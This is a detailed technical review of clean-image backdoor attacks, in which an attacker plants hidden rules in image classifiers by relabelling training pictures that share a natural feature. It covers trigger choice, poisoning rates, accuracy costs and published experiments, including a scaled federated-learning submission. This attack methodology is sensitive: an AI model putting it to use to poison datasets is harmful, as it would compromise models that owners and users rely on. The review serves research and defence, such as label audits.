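# Image backdoors planted by changing only training labels, with natural image content as the trigger

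## What the attack is and how it differs from other backdoors

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs a label for it, such as "truck" or "frog". Developers build one through supervised learning. They gather thousands of pictures, have people label each one correctly, and train a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The network learns to use whatever in the pictures predicts the labels, whether or not a person would look at the same thing.

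In a clean-image attack, the attacker plants a hidden rule in a model by changing some of the training labels and leaving every training image untouched. The rule can be triggered by something that ordinary photographs already contain, such as a kind of weather or a group of objects. In that case, nobody has to edit an image before or after training.

Tampering with training data is called poisoning. *Clean-Image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes backdoors from poisoning attacks that degrade a model's overall performance and from those that make it fail on particular test images. A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained model that produces an attacker's chosen output when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The wrong label that the attacker wants is the target label. On other inputs the model works much as its owner expects, so ordinary testing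 gives the owner little reason for suspicion.

The standard example of a backdoor attack is BadNets, which Gu and colleagues published in 2017. In its best-known demonstration, a classifier labeled a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever a small yellow sticker was on it (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*). The attacker stamps a pattern on some training pictures and gives them all the target label. Nothing else in those pictures fits the label, so the network learns to associate the pattern with the label.

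### The cloudy-day example

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (Rong et al., 2024) uses an example about the weather to explain how an attacker can do without the stamp. Suppose a company has 50,000 photographs, 5,000 in each of ten categories, and sends them out for labelling. (The proportions are those of CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of tiny colour pictures, but the cloud counts are invented.) One labeller wants the company's model to wrongly output "frog" for some images. The labeller marks all 2,500 photographs that show a cloudy sky as "frog", including cloudy trucks, ships and dogs. About 250 of these really are frogs, so their labels are correct. The labeller gives all the sunny photographs their correct labels.

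The company then trains its model in the usual way. Its data labels trucks under blue skies as trucks and trucks under clouds as frogs. Because the sky can account for this difference and the truck's shape cannot, a network that reduces its error on these labels will tend to learn the ten ordinary categories plus an exception that cloudy images are frogs. When somebody later photographs a truck on a cloudy day, the model outputs "frog".

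Rong and colleagues describe this as shortcut learning, the tendency of networks to learn an easy cue that predicts the label instead of the harder one their designers intended. BadNets adds the cue to the training images, whereas a clean-image attacker has to find one that is already there and relabel consistently, because each cloudy truck that keeps its true label is evidence against the rule. The weather example is only an illustration; in Rong and colleagues' experiments, an algorithm computed the trigger from a small square of pixels in one corner of the image.

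The attacker needs little more than the ability to see the images and write their labels. Chen and colleagues assume a labeller who cannot alter images, does not know the network's structure and takes no part in training.

### Other families of backdoor

Anyone who looks through a training set poisoned by BadNets may notice a stop sign labeled "speed limit". Clean-label attacks, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoid this by altering only images that already belong to the target class, so the labels stay correct. The attacker distorts these images slightly to make their real features harder to learn, then adds the trigger. Clean-image attacks, despite the similar name, do the opposite, changing labels and leaving the images unaltered.

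*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) instead uses an artificial trigger, such as a faint wave pattern across the whole image. Its attack, FLIP, plants the backdoor through labels alone, choosing the false labels so that training follows the path of a conventionally backdoored model. The trigger never appears in the training set, and the attacker must add it to an image to activate the backdoor.

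Chen and colleagues use natural triggers, which consist of content already present in unedited photographs. They attack multi-label classifiers, which predict whether each category on a list is present in an image. Their trigger is a combination of objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light in one street scene. The target label is a category that the attacker wants to remove, add or swap. For example, the model fails to report the traffic light, reports a truck that is not there, or reports a truck instead of the car.

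| What the attacker does | Edits training images | Gives false labels | Edits images at use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-and-relabel attack (BadNets) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clean-label attack | Yes | No | Yes |
| Label-only attack with an artificial trigger (FLIP, by Jha and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Label-only attack with a natural trigger (Chen and colleagues) | No | Yes | No |

Only the attack in the last row needs no image edit at any stage. Some published attacks don't fit a single row. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) uses real objects as triggers, including sunglasses and a tennis ball. Putting on the sunglasses requires no image edit, but the attacker must first add faint noise to the training pictures. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and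 colleagues, 2025) leaves the training pictures unchanged and relabels those that show some natural variation, such as background colour. At use, however, a generative network redraws the input to show the same variation. In the attack by Rong and colleagues, the attacker can either wait for a picture that already has the trigger or slightly alter one.

### Label flipping and accidental correlations

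Goldblum and colleagues trace label flipping, in which an attacker falsifies training labels, back to 2011 work on support vector machines, a kind of classifier that predates modern neural networks. The attacker's aim there was simply to produce a worse model. In a clean-image backdoor, the attacker has the same access but changes different labels for a different purpose. If the 2,250 false "frog" labels in the cloudy example were scattered at random over the collection, no feature of the pictures would predict which labels were wrong, so the attacker would have no rule to use later. The remaining harm would be a general loss of accuracy, which the company can measure on a test set.

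An accidental spurious correlation can look much more like a planted backdoor. If most of the frogs in an untampered training set happen to sit under clouds, the model may learn to treat clouds as a sign of a frog. Dao and colleagues found a case of this kind in their photographs of volunteers' faces. A model trained without any trigger pictures mistook about 26% of one volunteer's sunglasses pictures for a particular other volunteer. They suspect that the second person's everyday eyeglasses resemble the sunglasses, and they point out that an attacker could look for such a bias and choose a trigger to fit it.

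An accident and an attack may be indistinguishable from the model's behaviour, since in both cases the model classifies cloudy images as frogs. The training data differ, because the attack involves thousands of false labels, while every label in the accidental case is true. The data's owner can look for false labels through redundant labelling, which means collecting several independent labels for each image and combining them, for instance by majority vote. Another option is a label audit, which looks for wrong labels in a dataset before the final model is trained. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studies audits of this kind against FLIP. Neither check would find anything in the accidental case.

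### Is it a backdoor at all?

Rong and colleagues deny that the attack by Chen and colleagues is a traditional backdoor. An attacker whose trigger is a stamp or a wave pattern can add it to any clean picture to fool the model, but one whose trigger is the combination of pedestrian, car and traffic light needs pictures that already contain all three. Rong and colleagues write that this attacker "cannot manipulate it freely". They also argue that combinations of categories make no sense as triggers where each picture carries one label.

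Older definitions support the complaint about control. Goldblum and colleagues describe a trigger as a pattern "easily applied to any input", and they mainly distinguish backdoor attacks, which need access to inputs after deployment, from attacks that only tamper with training data. Read strictly, this means that poisoning the labels and doing nothing after deployment is not a backdoor attack.

Chen and colleagues had in effect answered this objection a year before it was raised. They wrote that the adversary can create an image that contains all the listed categories, whatever the shape, size or position of each. For example, anyone can be photographed next to a car at a traffic light, or put such a picture together on a computer. This seems right for common objects but much less so for triggers like the weather, which nobody can arrange. It also has limited experimental support. Chen and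 colleagues measured success on photographs that already contained the trigger. Their one test with composed pictures used television screens pasted into photographs of cars, but they had also put composed pictures into the training set, so the test does not show that a backdoor planted through labels alone responds to composed pictures.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) argue in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that backdoors are more dangerous when they work on unmodified inputs. They call these semantic backdoors, and one of their examples makes a model classify all purple cars as birds. They study a setting where many devices jointly train one model and the attacker controls the whole training process on a device. That is far more control than a labeller has, but the planted rules are of the same sort. They argue that an attacker who can edit the input at use hardly needs a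 backdoor, because small deliberate distortions (adversarial examples) will also fool a model without one. But making cars read a certain advertisement as a stop sign without a backdoor would require visibly tampering with hundreds of billboards, whereas a backdoor causes the mistake in every car that runs the model, with no further action by the attacker.

Most papers use "backdoor" in the wider sense, which includes attacks triggered by natural image content. Jha and colleagues classify attacks that change predictions on clean pictures as "triggerless" poisoning, but they still list Chen and colleagues among the label-only backdoors. A survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), and a later paper, *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), both use the semantic category, with green cars as the usual example. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang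 and colleagues, 2025) includes clothing colour and background objects among triggers, although its formula for attack success still assumes an operation that adds the trigger to a picture.

The difference in what the attacker can do matters more than the name. Someone who wants to get past a particular face scanner on a particular morning needs a trigger that works on demand. But if the goal is to make cars overlook traffic lights at busy crossings, a trigger that already occurs in the scene is better because no one has to be there to supply it. The drawback is that innocent people set it off too. Dao and colleagues give this as a reason for limiting their attack to one person's face, because if anybody's sunglasses worked, honest users would discover the fault by accident and report it.

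### The measures

The cloudy example supplies numbers for most of the quantities that researchers report. Trigger frequency is the share of all training images that contain the trigger: 2,500 of 50,000, or 5%. The relabelled share is the fraction that the attacker relabels among images that contain the trigger and do not already carry the target label. There are 2,250 such images, and the labeller changed them all, which makes 100%. The poisoning rate is the share of all training examples whose labels the attacker changes, here 2,250 of 50,000, or 4.5%. In general

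poisoning rate = relabelled share × (trigger frequency − share of images that show the trigger and already carry the target label).

If a labeller changed the labels of only half of the cloudy pictures, the relabelled share would be 50%, the poisoning rate would be 2.25%, and the other 1,125 cloudy pictures in the data would contradict the rule.

Published poisoning rates are not directly comparable because papers calculate them with different denominators. Rong and colleagues count every image that has the trigger, including those already in the target class, so their 5% slightly overstates the share of false labels. Xu and colleagues divide by the number of images outside the target class, so their 0.5% on CIFAR-10 means 225 labels, or 0.45% of the training set. Dao and colleagues divide by the size of the target class alone.

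Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on an untampered test set. For multi-label classifiers, the usual equivalent is mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well the model ranks pictures that contain a category above pictures that do not, averaged over all categories.

Attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Rong and colleagues split it in two. The natural success rate covers unedited test images that already contain the trigger. The edited success rate, which they call "manual", covers images that lacked the trigger until the attacker edited them to add it. Both rates exclude images whose true label is the target label, because a correct answer on those would be counted as a successful attack.

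A network without a backdoor can also make the errors an attacker wants. Dey and Islam trained a network on entirely clean CIFAR-10 labels and then showed it pictures with an artificial trigger. It classified 6.1% of the dogs as cats but only 0.1% of the trucks as deer, because dogs and cats look alike. Chen and colleagues exclude such errors by testing the backdoor only on pictures that a clean model classifies correctly.

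## When a model can learn the false labelling rule, and what it costs in accuracy

Rong and colleagues write a natural trigger as a function f(x) that equals 1 when the picture x has the trigger feature and 0 when it does not. In the cloudy-day example, f(x) is 1 for every cloudy photograph. During training, the model has to learn something close to f from the pictures and labels alone.

### Why every picture with the feature needs the false label

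An attacker can falsify only so many labels before the data look careless or the model gets noticeably worse. Rong and colleagues therefore fix the poisoning rate first and require the trigger frequency to equal it, a condition they call ratio consistence. If the feature is more common than that, some pictures with it keep their true labels. If it is very rare, the network gets few examples of the rule and may memorise those pictures instead of learning what they share. When the two rates are equal, the relabelled share is 100% by their way of counting.

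If a training set has 50,000 pictures in ten equal classes, and a feature appears in 2% of each class, then 1,000 pictures have the feature, 100 per class. The 100 in the target class already have the label the attacker wants. Relabelling the other 900 gives a poisoning rate of 1.8%. All 1,000 pictures with the feature then have the target label, so no training picture contradicts the false rule.

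Now suppose the attacker relabels only 450 of the 900, chosen at random. Of the 100 trucks with the feature, about 50 now have the label "frog" and 50 still have the label "truck", so half the evidence contradicts the rule. Standard training penalises a network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded label. If a fraction r of these trucks have the label "frog", and the network cannot tell which ones, its average penalty for giving "frog" a probability p is

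−r log p − (1 − r) log(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = r. At r = 0.5 the network has no preference. At r = 0.4 its best answer is "truck" every time, and the backdoor does nothing even though the attacker has falsified 360 labels. At r = 0.6 its best answer is "frog" every time.

Real networks won't show such a sharp step. If a blurry picture leaves the network 60% sure of a truck and 40% sure of a car, the probability left for the true label is split between those two classes, so "frog" becomes the most likely label at any r above 0.375. A network can also memorise some of the 450 pictures individually, which lowers its training error without changing how it treats new pictures.

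An attacker who can change only 450 labels probably does better to relabel every picture with a given feature than to relabel half the pictures with a feature twice as common. Rong and colleagues give each training picture a numerical score, rank the pictures, and set the cut-off so that the number above it equals the number of labels they can change. With 50,000 pictures and a rate of 5%, the 2,500 highest-scoring pictures have the feature by definition. An attacker could do the same with brightness. However, pictures just below the cut-off keep their true labels and look almost the same as those just above it, so some contradiction remains near the cut-off. An object such as a traffic light avoids this problem because it is either in the picture or not, but the attacker can't choose how many pictures in the data contain one.

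### Rival cues

Even when the false labels follow a consistent rule, the network may fit them using a different cue. Suppose trucks photographed under cloud are labelled as frogs. Cloudy photographs tend to be dim, so the network might learn to label dim pictures as frogs. It would then misclassify trucks at dusk and correctly classify some trucks under bright cloud. Rong and colleagues ask for what they call shortcut priority, which means the labelling rule f should be simple enough for the network to learn before it finds a different cue. Otherwise the attacker cannot control precisely what activates the backdoor. Their own f compares a weighted sum of the pixel values in one small corner with a threshold, which is roughly what a single filter in an image network computes.

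Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that decide which features a network uses. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the training labels, and availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input. A network may rely on a highly available feature over a more predictive one. The relabelled share determines a planted trigger's predictivity, while the attacker's choice of f mostly determines its availability. The two properties may be linked. In experiments reported in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut was more available when it correlated more strongly with the true label. If that carries over to planted rules, leaving some pictures correctly labelled would make the trigger both less predictive and less available.

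*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in one simple setting, a network learns an easy cue first. The setting is a two-layer network whose true label depends on a pair of features jointly, while a single misleading feature also correlates with the label. Stochastic gradient descent (the usual training method, which adjusts the network on small batches of examples) learns the misleading feature first, and exponentially fast. The stronger the correlation, the more it holds back learning of the true signal. At maximal strength, the misleading feature dominates even when there are enough examples to learn the true signal in its absence. For weaker, constant correlations, the paper has only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network can eventually learn the true signal but does not forget the misleading feature.

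It is less clear how far this applies to a planted trigger. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a similar proof, for a different simplified model, that the network ignores the true feature early in training when the spurious feature is both strong and frequent, a condition that a trigger in 2% of pictures does not meet. But a fully relabelled trigger does have an advantage over an ordinary spurious cue. The true cue gives the wrong answer on the 900 relabelled pictures, so the shape of the truck cannot help the network fit them. The network has to use f, use something correlated with f, or memorise the pictures. The theorems support choosing a simple f, but they don't show that a network will learn a rare one early.

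### The cost in clean accuracy

Ordinary test pictures have the feature too. In the worked example, an untampered test set of 10,000 pictures contains about 200 with the feature, 180 of them outside the target class. A network that has learned the rule perfectly gets all 180 wrong, so clean accuracy falls by up to 1.8 points. The loss is slightly smaller in practice because a clean network would have got a few of those pictures wrong anyway. When the network applies the rule only some of the time, the general estimate is

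accuracy loss ≈ trigger frequency outside the target class × natural success rate.

At a natural success rate of 80%, the model in the example loses about 1.4 points of accuracy. Rong and colleagues use a 5% trigger by default and report a natural success rate of about 90% for one of their networks, which implies a loss of roughly four points. These estimates leave out any accuracy lost on pictures without the feature. For example, a network that has learned "dim" instead of "cloudy" also loses accuracy on pictures taken at dusk.

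In the published version of their paper, Xu and colleagues write that the loss in accuracy is "directly proportional to the poison rate". They withdraw this claim in their July 2026 revision, writing instead that the loss depends on the rule the network learns and need not equal the poisoning rate. For example, when 40% of the 900 pictures are relabelled, a poisoning rate of 0.72%, the idealised learner above loses no accuracy because it does not learn the rule. When 60% are relabelled, a rate of 1.08%, it loses the full 1.8 points.

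With a natural trigger, every test picture on which the backdoor works counts as an error, so the attack itself lowers accuracy. An attacker can reduce this loss only by choosing a rarer feature, which also makes the backdoor fire less often. A feature in 0.1% of the pictures needs 45 false labels and lowers accuracy by at most 0.09 points. On a test set of 10,000 pictures, a model with 93% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.25 points from the choice of test pictures alone, so a drop this small would probably go unnoticed. An attacker targeting a rare scene may not mind that the backdoor works only there.

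An owner can notice even a 1.8-point loss only if they know what the accuracy should have been, and they have no clean copy of the model for comparison. If the same labeller also labelled the test set and followed the same rule there, the backdoored model's predictions would match the false test labels, and the measured accuracy would not fall.

In the example, each class outside the target loses two points of accuracy. Suppose instead that all 1,000 pictures with the feature are trucks. The overall loss is at most two points, but accuracy on trucks falls by as much as 20 points, which an owner who checks each class separately will probably notice. Xu and colleagues measured a similar gap for FLIP, the label-only attack with an artificial trigger. It lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on average and by up to 13.3 points in the class it attacked.

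Attackers who add an artificial trigger to pictures can avoid most of this accuracy loss. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) derives bounds on the error of a poisoned model and concludes that the best trigger of a given size moves a picture in the direction where the density of clean data falls off fastest. Few ordinary pictures lie there, so the backdoor rule rarely conflicts with the normal task. For linear-type classifiers on simplified data, *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) finds that the most effective trigger lies in the direction where clean data vary least, and that clean accuracy rises as the trigger in the training data gets stronger. An attacker who changes only labels cannot choose a trigger this way, because the trigger must already appear in ordinary pictures for there to be anything to relabel.

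### Choosing a feature that costs little

Xu and colleagues try to reduce the loss of accuracy by searching for a feature that meets three conditions. Existence means the feature already appears in the training pictures. Separability means a network can easily tell pictures with the feature from pictures without it, so a few false labels are enough. Irrelevance means the feature has nothing to do with the classes. A blue tint might meet this last condition, but "has wheels" would fail it badly, since relabelling every picture with wheels would wreck the truck and car classes.

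The search uses three networks. A generator redraws a picture in either of two versions, a recogniser learns to tell the versions apart, and a third network pushes the redrawn pictures to look real. All three receive the picture's true class, which encourages the generator to vary something other than the class. The revised paper acknowledges that this does not guarantee the varied feature is unrelated to the class, and relies on experiments to check.

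The published paper also has a theoretical argument for separability. Let z be 1 for the pictures that the attacker relabels and 0 for the rest, and consider only the 45,000 pictures outside the target class, of which 900, or 2%, have z = 1. Assume that a picture leaves no doubt about its true class. The only uncertainty about its poisoned label is then whether the attacker relabelled it. Before anyone looks at the picture, that uncertainty (the entropy of z) is about 0.14 bits. Looking at the picture removes an amount equal to the weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups,

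JSD = 0.02 × KL(P₁ ‖ M) + 0.98 × KL(P₀ ‖ M),

averaged over the classes. Here P₁ and P₀ are the distributions of pictures with and without the feature in a class, M is their mixture in the proportions 2 to 98, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the groups do not overlap at all, the divergence reaches its maximum of 0.14 bits and no uncertainty is left. If they overlap completely it is zero, and the false labels are indistinguishable from random errors in 2% of the data. The less the groups overlap, the less uncertain the poisoned label is, given the picture.

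This argument shows only that a rule linking pictures to poisoned labels exists, so that a perfect learner with unlimited data could find it. It does not establish Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the victim's network can readily learn the rule and that a high attack success rate follows. Suppose the attacker relabels every picture whose pixel values add up to a multiple of 50. About 2% of pictures in every class qualify, and they do not overlap with the rest at all, so the divergence is at its maximum and the uncertainty is zero. Yet a network trained on 900 of these labels would almost certainly find no pattern and would have to memorise them.

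The search procedure would be unlikely to pick such a feature, because its recogniser, also a neural network, has to tell the two versions apart. The recogniser's success is decent evidence that the victim's network could learn the same distinction. But the recogniser trains on a steady supply of generated pictures with known answers, whereas the victim's network may get only 225 false labels among 50,000.

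### The bound that replaced the argument

The revision of July 2026 drops the entropy claim and proves something more modest. Xu and colleagues define δ as the probability that the trained model fails to give the target label to a new picture of the kind the attacker relabelled. They define ε as the total variation distance between those pictures and the ones that the attacker feeds to the model later, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any set of pictures. Then

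attack success rate ≥ 1 − δ − ε.

The proof uses the set of all pictures that the model assigns to the target label. The relabelled kind of picture falls in that set with probability 1 − δ, and by the definition of ε, the later pictures fall in it with a probability at most ε lower. For example, if the model misses 5% of the relabelled kind (δ = 0.05) and the redrawn pictures differ from them by ε = 0.1, the attack succeeds at least 85% of the time.

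The bound is useful for attackers who redraw pictures because it separates what the victim's model has to learn from how good the redrawing has to be. For an attacker who waits for unedited pictures, ε is zero, provided that the pictures the model later receives come from the same source as the training data. The bound then reduces to a natural success rate of 1 − δ, which is true by definition. This attacker's success therefore depends on how small δ is after training on a few hundred false labels. Xu and colleagues state that the bound does not determine δ and does not guarantee clean accuracy.

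*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) connects a model's errors on the poisoned training set to its errors on new pictures with the trigger, but it covers attackers who add a trigger to correctly labelled pictures. It finds that poisoning a small share of the data is enough only under certain conditions, one of which is that the trigger must be similar, within a fixed factor, on the target class and on other classes. For an attacker who changes only labels, the nearest equivalent would be to falsify labels in every class the rule should cover, since 900 relabelled trucks would do little to make a network treat a ship with the same feature the same way.

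## Experiments that relabel images sharing one visible feature

Only experiments can show whether a real network learns a rule from a few hundred false labels. The most direct test would be to take a standard image collection, relabel every picture that has some feature a person can name, train a network in the ordinary way, and test it on new pictures with that feature. Researchers have come close to this design several times, but they usually gave the attacker some extra power, and it matters how much of the attack's success that power explains.

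### Cars labelled as birds

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested their semantic backdoors on CIFAR-10 in federated learning, with 100 simulated devices. In each round, a central server sent the current model to ten random devices, each device trained it further on its own images, and the server averaged the results into the next version.

The triggers were unusual cars already in CIFAR-10: 30 pictures of green cars, 21 of cars with racing stripes and 12 of cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes. The attacker labelled these cars "bird". The green cars make up 0.06% of the 50,000 images, so a backdoor that misclassified every green car would lower clean accuracy by only about 0.06 points. The paper reports no effect on clean accuracy.

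The false labels were a small part of the attack. On its own device, the attacker put 20 backdoor pictures into every batch of 64, made six passes over its data where honest devices made two, and used a lower learning rate. It added faint random noise to the backdoor pictures to help the model generalise, so strictly speaking it edited the training images too. Most importantly, it could alter the model it sent back. If G is the current joint model, the server computes

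new model = G + (1/100) × (sum of the ten changes that the devices send).

An honest device sends the difference between its newly trained model and the current joint model G, and a hundredth of that difference is added to G. The attacker trained a backdoored model X and sent 100 × (X − G). Late in training, the honest devices' changes roughly cancel out, so the new joint model is nearly X.

After one such submission, the joint model labelled almost 100% of the backdoor test pictures "bird", and the effect faded gradually over the following rounds. The test pictures were 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three photographs that the attacker had kept out of its training data. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, object that the experiment never tested the backdoor on held-out green cars. The three photographs were held out, so this isn't quite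 right, but they are weak evidence about green cars in general.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also ran a baseline attack that is closer to what a labeller could do. The attacker's devices trained on the mislabelled cars but did not scale up what they sent back. A single submission failed to plant the backdoor. With repeated submissions, the attacker had to control 20% of the devices to match what the full attack did with 1%.

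The baseline failed because the server averaged the attacker's model with honest ones, so its failure doesn't show that false labels are weak in general. A company that pools its pictures and trains one model does no such averaging. But in pooled training, the 27 green cars would make up only about one in every 1,850 pictures, whereas they could fill nearly a third of each batch on the attacker's device. The experiment doesn't show whether 27 false labels would be enough in pooled training.

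The experimenters also arranged the data so that no honest device held a picture with the trigger. They say the attack still works without this arrangement, but the backdoor fades faster. The striped wall made a better trigger than green paint, although it had fewer than half as many pictures. They suspect that green cars were more similar to the pictures on the honest devices, which fits the earlier argument that correctly labelled pictures contradict the rule.

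Later federated experiments have reused these cars. *Anomaly Localization in Model Gradients Under Backdoor Attacks Against Federated Learning* (2021) labels striped cars as birds on the attacker's devices. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) uses the striped wall and removes the trigger pictures from both the honest devices and the test set, so clean accuracy does not include the backdoor's errors on those pictures. A more recent attack, *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), uses an image-editing model to put sunglasses on the people in the training pictures instead of finding natural examples. The results look natural, but the attack requires editing the pictures.

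### Finding trigger objects in existing annotations

Searching a collection by hand for green cars works for one experiment but is slow as a general method. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) automates the search. The team wanted training data for "physical" backdoors, whose triggers are real objects in the scene. An earlier face-recognition experiment of this kind had required more than 3,000 specially taken photographs. Wenger's team reasoned that public collections must already contain many pictures of, say, a table with a pencil on it, and that relabelling all of them as "chair" would make the pencil a trigger.

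The researchers searched two image collections, Open Images and ImageNet. Open Images has about 1.7 million pictures, with human-checked annotations for 483 kinds of object and an average of nearly ten objects per picture. ImageNet has 1.3 million training pictures but only one label for each, so they used another network to identify the remaining objects. They chose the confidence cut-off for that network's output by checking 20 pictures by hand, and even the best setting gave 14 wrong objects and missed 16.

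1. For every pair of objects, count the pictures that contain both. A picture with jeans, a guitar and a chair adds one to three of these counts.
2. Treat each object as a point in a graph, and link two objects if they appear together in at least 15 pictures.
3. Rank the objects by how central they are in the graph. A central object appears alongside many others and could therefore act as a trigger for many classes.
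4. For each of the top candidates, list the objects directly linked to it. These are the classes it might poison.
5. From that list, keep the largest group of objects that have no links to one another. Finding the largest group exactly can take impractically long, so the program runs a fast approximate method several times.
6. Discard any trigger left with fewer than five classes, counting only classes with at least 200 pictures without the trigger and 50 with it.

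For step 3 they compared four measures of centrality, and the most consistent was betweenness. The betweenness of object i is

c(i) = Σ σ_jk(i) / σ_jk,

where σ_jk is the number of shortest paths through the graph between objects j and k, σ_jk(i) is the number of those that pass through i, and the sum runs over all pairs j and k. Step 5 guards against a rival cue. Suppose the trigger is jeans, and the chosen classes include both motorcycles and helmets. Many pictures would show a motorcycle and a helmet together, and the network might come to treat the helmet as a sign of the target label.

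Wenger and colleagues also excluded triggers such as "human hand", because people often appear in photographs by accident and would set off the backdoor. Many candidates remained. In Open Images, jeans could serve as the trigger for poisoning classes including guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas, skateboards and horses. In ImageNet, a chain-link fence could serve for tigers, cougars and toucans, presumably because they are photographed in zoos, and a doormat could serve for several breeds of dog.

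They then built small training sets of ten classes, with at least 250 trigger-free pictures in each class. They added pictures with the trigger, all relabelled as one target class, until these made up 20% of the set, which is about 625 false labels at the smallest size. They started from a network already trained on ImageNet and retrained its last layers. The table gives averages over the three most central triggers, with each model trained three times using different target labels.

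| Training data | Open Images: clean accuracy | Open Images: attack success | ImageNet: clean accuracy | ImageNet: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 79% | 0% | 81% | 0% |
| Backdoor, step 5 left out | 58% | 63% | 59% | 71% |
| Backdoor, all steps | 72% | 68% | 70% | 58% |

Step 5 clearly helps on Open Images. On ImageNet it raises clean accuracy by 11 points and lowers attack success by 13, but runs vary by 8 to 10 points, so the drop may be partly chance. Attack success also varied with the network design, ranging from 61% to 75% across four designs for the jeans trigger in Open Images.

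The backdoor reduces accuracy by more than the table shows. Wenger and colleagues measure clean accuracy only on pictures without the trigger, so the drop from 79% to 72% excludes the mistakes that the backdoor causes by design. If one in five test pictures had the trigger and came from outside the target class, the Open Images model could score at most 64%.

The paper assumes an attacker who can add poisoned data but cannot change the model's parameters. Nobody edited a picture, and the training was ordinary. In these respects the experiment is closer to a clean-image attack than the federated experiments are. But the experimenters also chose the classes and pictures in the training set, and they left the trigger out of every correctly labelled picture, so 100% of the pictures with the trigger were relabelled. A labeller working on the whole of Open Images could not leave pictures out, and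 would have to relabel every picture with jeans in it to reach the same share.

The researchers also added ten randomly chosen unpoisoned classes to the set for the jeans trigger, again after removing pictures in which the new classes appeared together with the poisoned ones. Attack success was 63% on Open Images and 58% on ImageNet, with clean accuracy at 69% and 64%. So a network can learn a nameable object as a trigger from relabelled, unedited photographs when a fifth of its training images pair the object with the attacker's chosen label and hardly any pair it with another label. The experiments didn't test rates as low as 1%, so they don't show whether a labeller could succeed by relabelling that few images.

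### Adding mislabelled pictures of one subgroup

Jagielski and colleagues used far fewer false labels. Their attacker wants a model to fail on a subpopulation, meaning a group of similar inputs, and to work normally elsewhere. The attacker does not edit the pictures given to the trained model and "can modify the training set only by adding new points". It never sees the victim's data but has its own pictures from the same source, and in most of the experiments it knows the design of the victim's network.

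The CIFAR-10 experiment splits the 50,000 training pictures evenly between the victim and the attacker. The attacker trains a network on its half, records how the last layer represents each picture, compresses each representation to ten numbers, and groups similar pictures into 100 clusters. It then picks a cluster, gives its own pictures from that cluster a single wrong label, and adds them to the victim's data. The number added is α times the size of the cluster.

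Damage is the rise in the error rate, in percentage points, on new test pictures from the chosen cluster. The table shows results for a large network pretrained on ImageNet, whose accuracy without an attack was 86.3%. The second column is calculated as α / (1 + α), which assumes that the cluster is equally common in both halves of the data.

| α | False share of the cluster's labels | Worst-hit cluster | Average of the worst five | Average of the worst ten |
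|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 42.6 | 29.4 | 20.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 73.8 | 61.6 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 67% | 74.2 | 62.7 | 51.1 |

The paper gives two figures, 126 and 144, for the number of pictures added to produce the 74-point result. With either figure, the false labels make up little more than 0.5% of the training set. For the five worst-hit clusters at α = 1, error on all other pictures rose by an average of only 1.3 points.

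The idealised learner described earlier learns nothing when a third of the labels are false, yet here one cluster lost more than 40 points at that level. This is partly because damage includes any mistake, not only a switch to the attacker's label. The columns also show the most damaged of 100 clusters, which the researchers could identify only after seeing the results, so an attacker choosing clusters in advance should expect less damage. The attack was weaker when the attacker didn't know the victim's network design and formed the clusters using a different one, with most clusters losing only 15 to 16 points. A smaller network that wasn't pretrained on ImageNet also lost less, at 32.7 points on the worst five clusters at α = 1.

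Jagielski and colleagues show that some of these clusters make sense to a person, although no person picked them as features. They also tested groups defined by combinations of race and age band, using UTKFace, a collection of face photographs annotated for age, gender and race. The model's task was to tell men from women, and the victim had 7,000 training pictures. In this test they retrained only the last layer of the network, which had 84.6% accuracy without an attack.

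With two false labels added for every existing picture in a group, accuracy fell by an average of 19.2 points in the five worst-hit groups, compared with 33.5 for clusters on the same network. Accuracy on Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60 fell from 100% to 60%. The drop was the same at all three values of α, which suggests that the test set contained only a handful of such faces. Accuracy on white people aged 30 to 45 fell by 15.2 points.

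Named groups were harder to attack than clusters, at least at this dose. At α = 1 the worst five named groups and the worst five clusters did about equally badly, at 14.0 and 13.2 points. Cluster attacks did much more damage to the large fully trained network than to the one with only a retrained last layer, but Jagielski and colleagues give no results for named groups on the fully trained network.

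The attacker in these experiments adds pictures instead of relabelling existing ones, so all the victim's own pictures from the group keep their correct labels and contradict the false rule. A labeller who relabelled the same number of existing pictures would remove one correct example for each false one, and at α = 1 would leave no correct ones. In this respect, the experiments probably understate what a labeller could do. *Fragile Giants* (2024), a later paper on subpopulation attacks, defines label flipping as a transformation of the existing training data, which is closer to the labeller's case.

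### Newer attacks that change only labels

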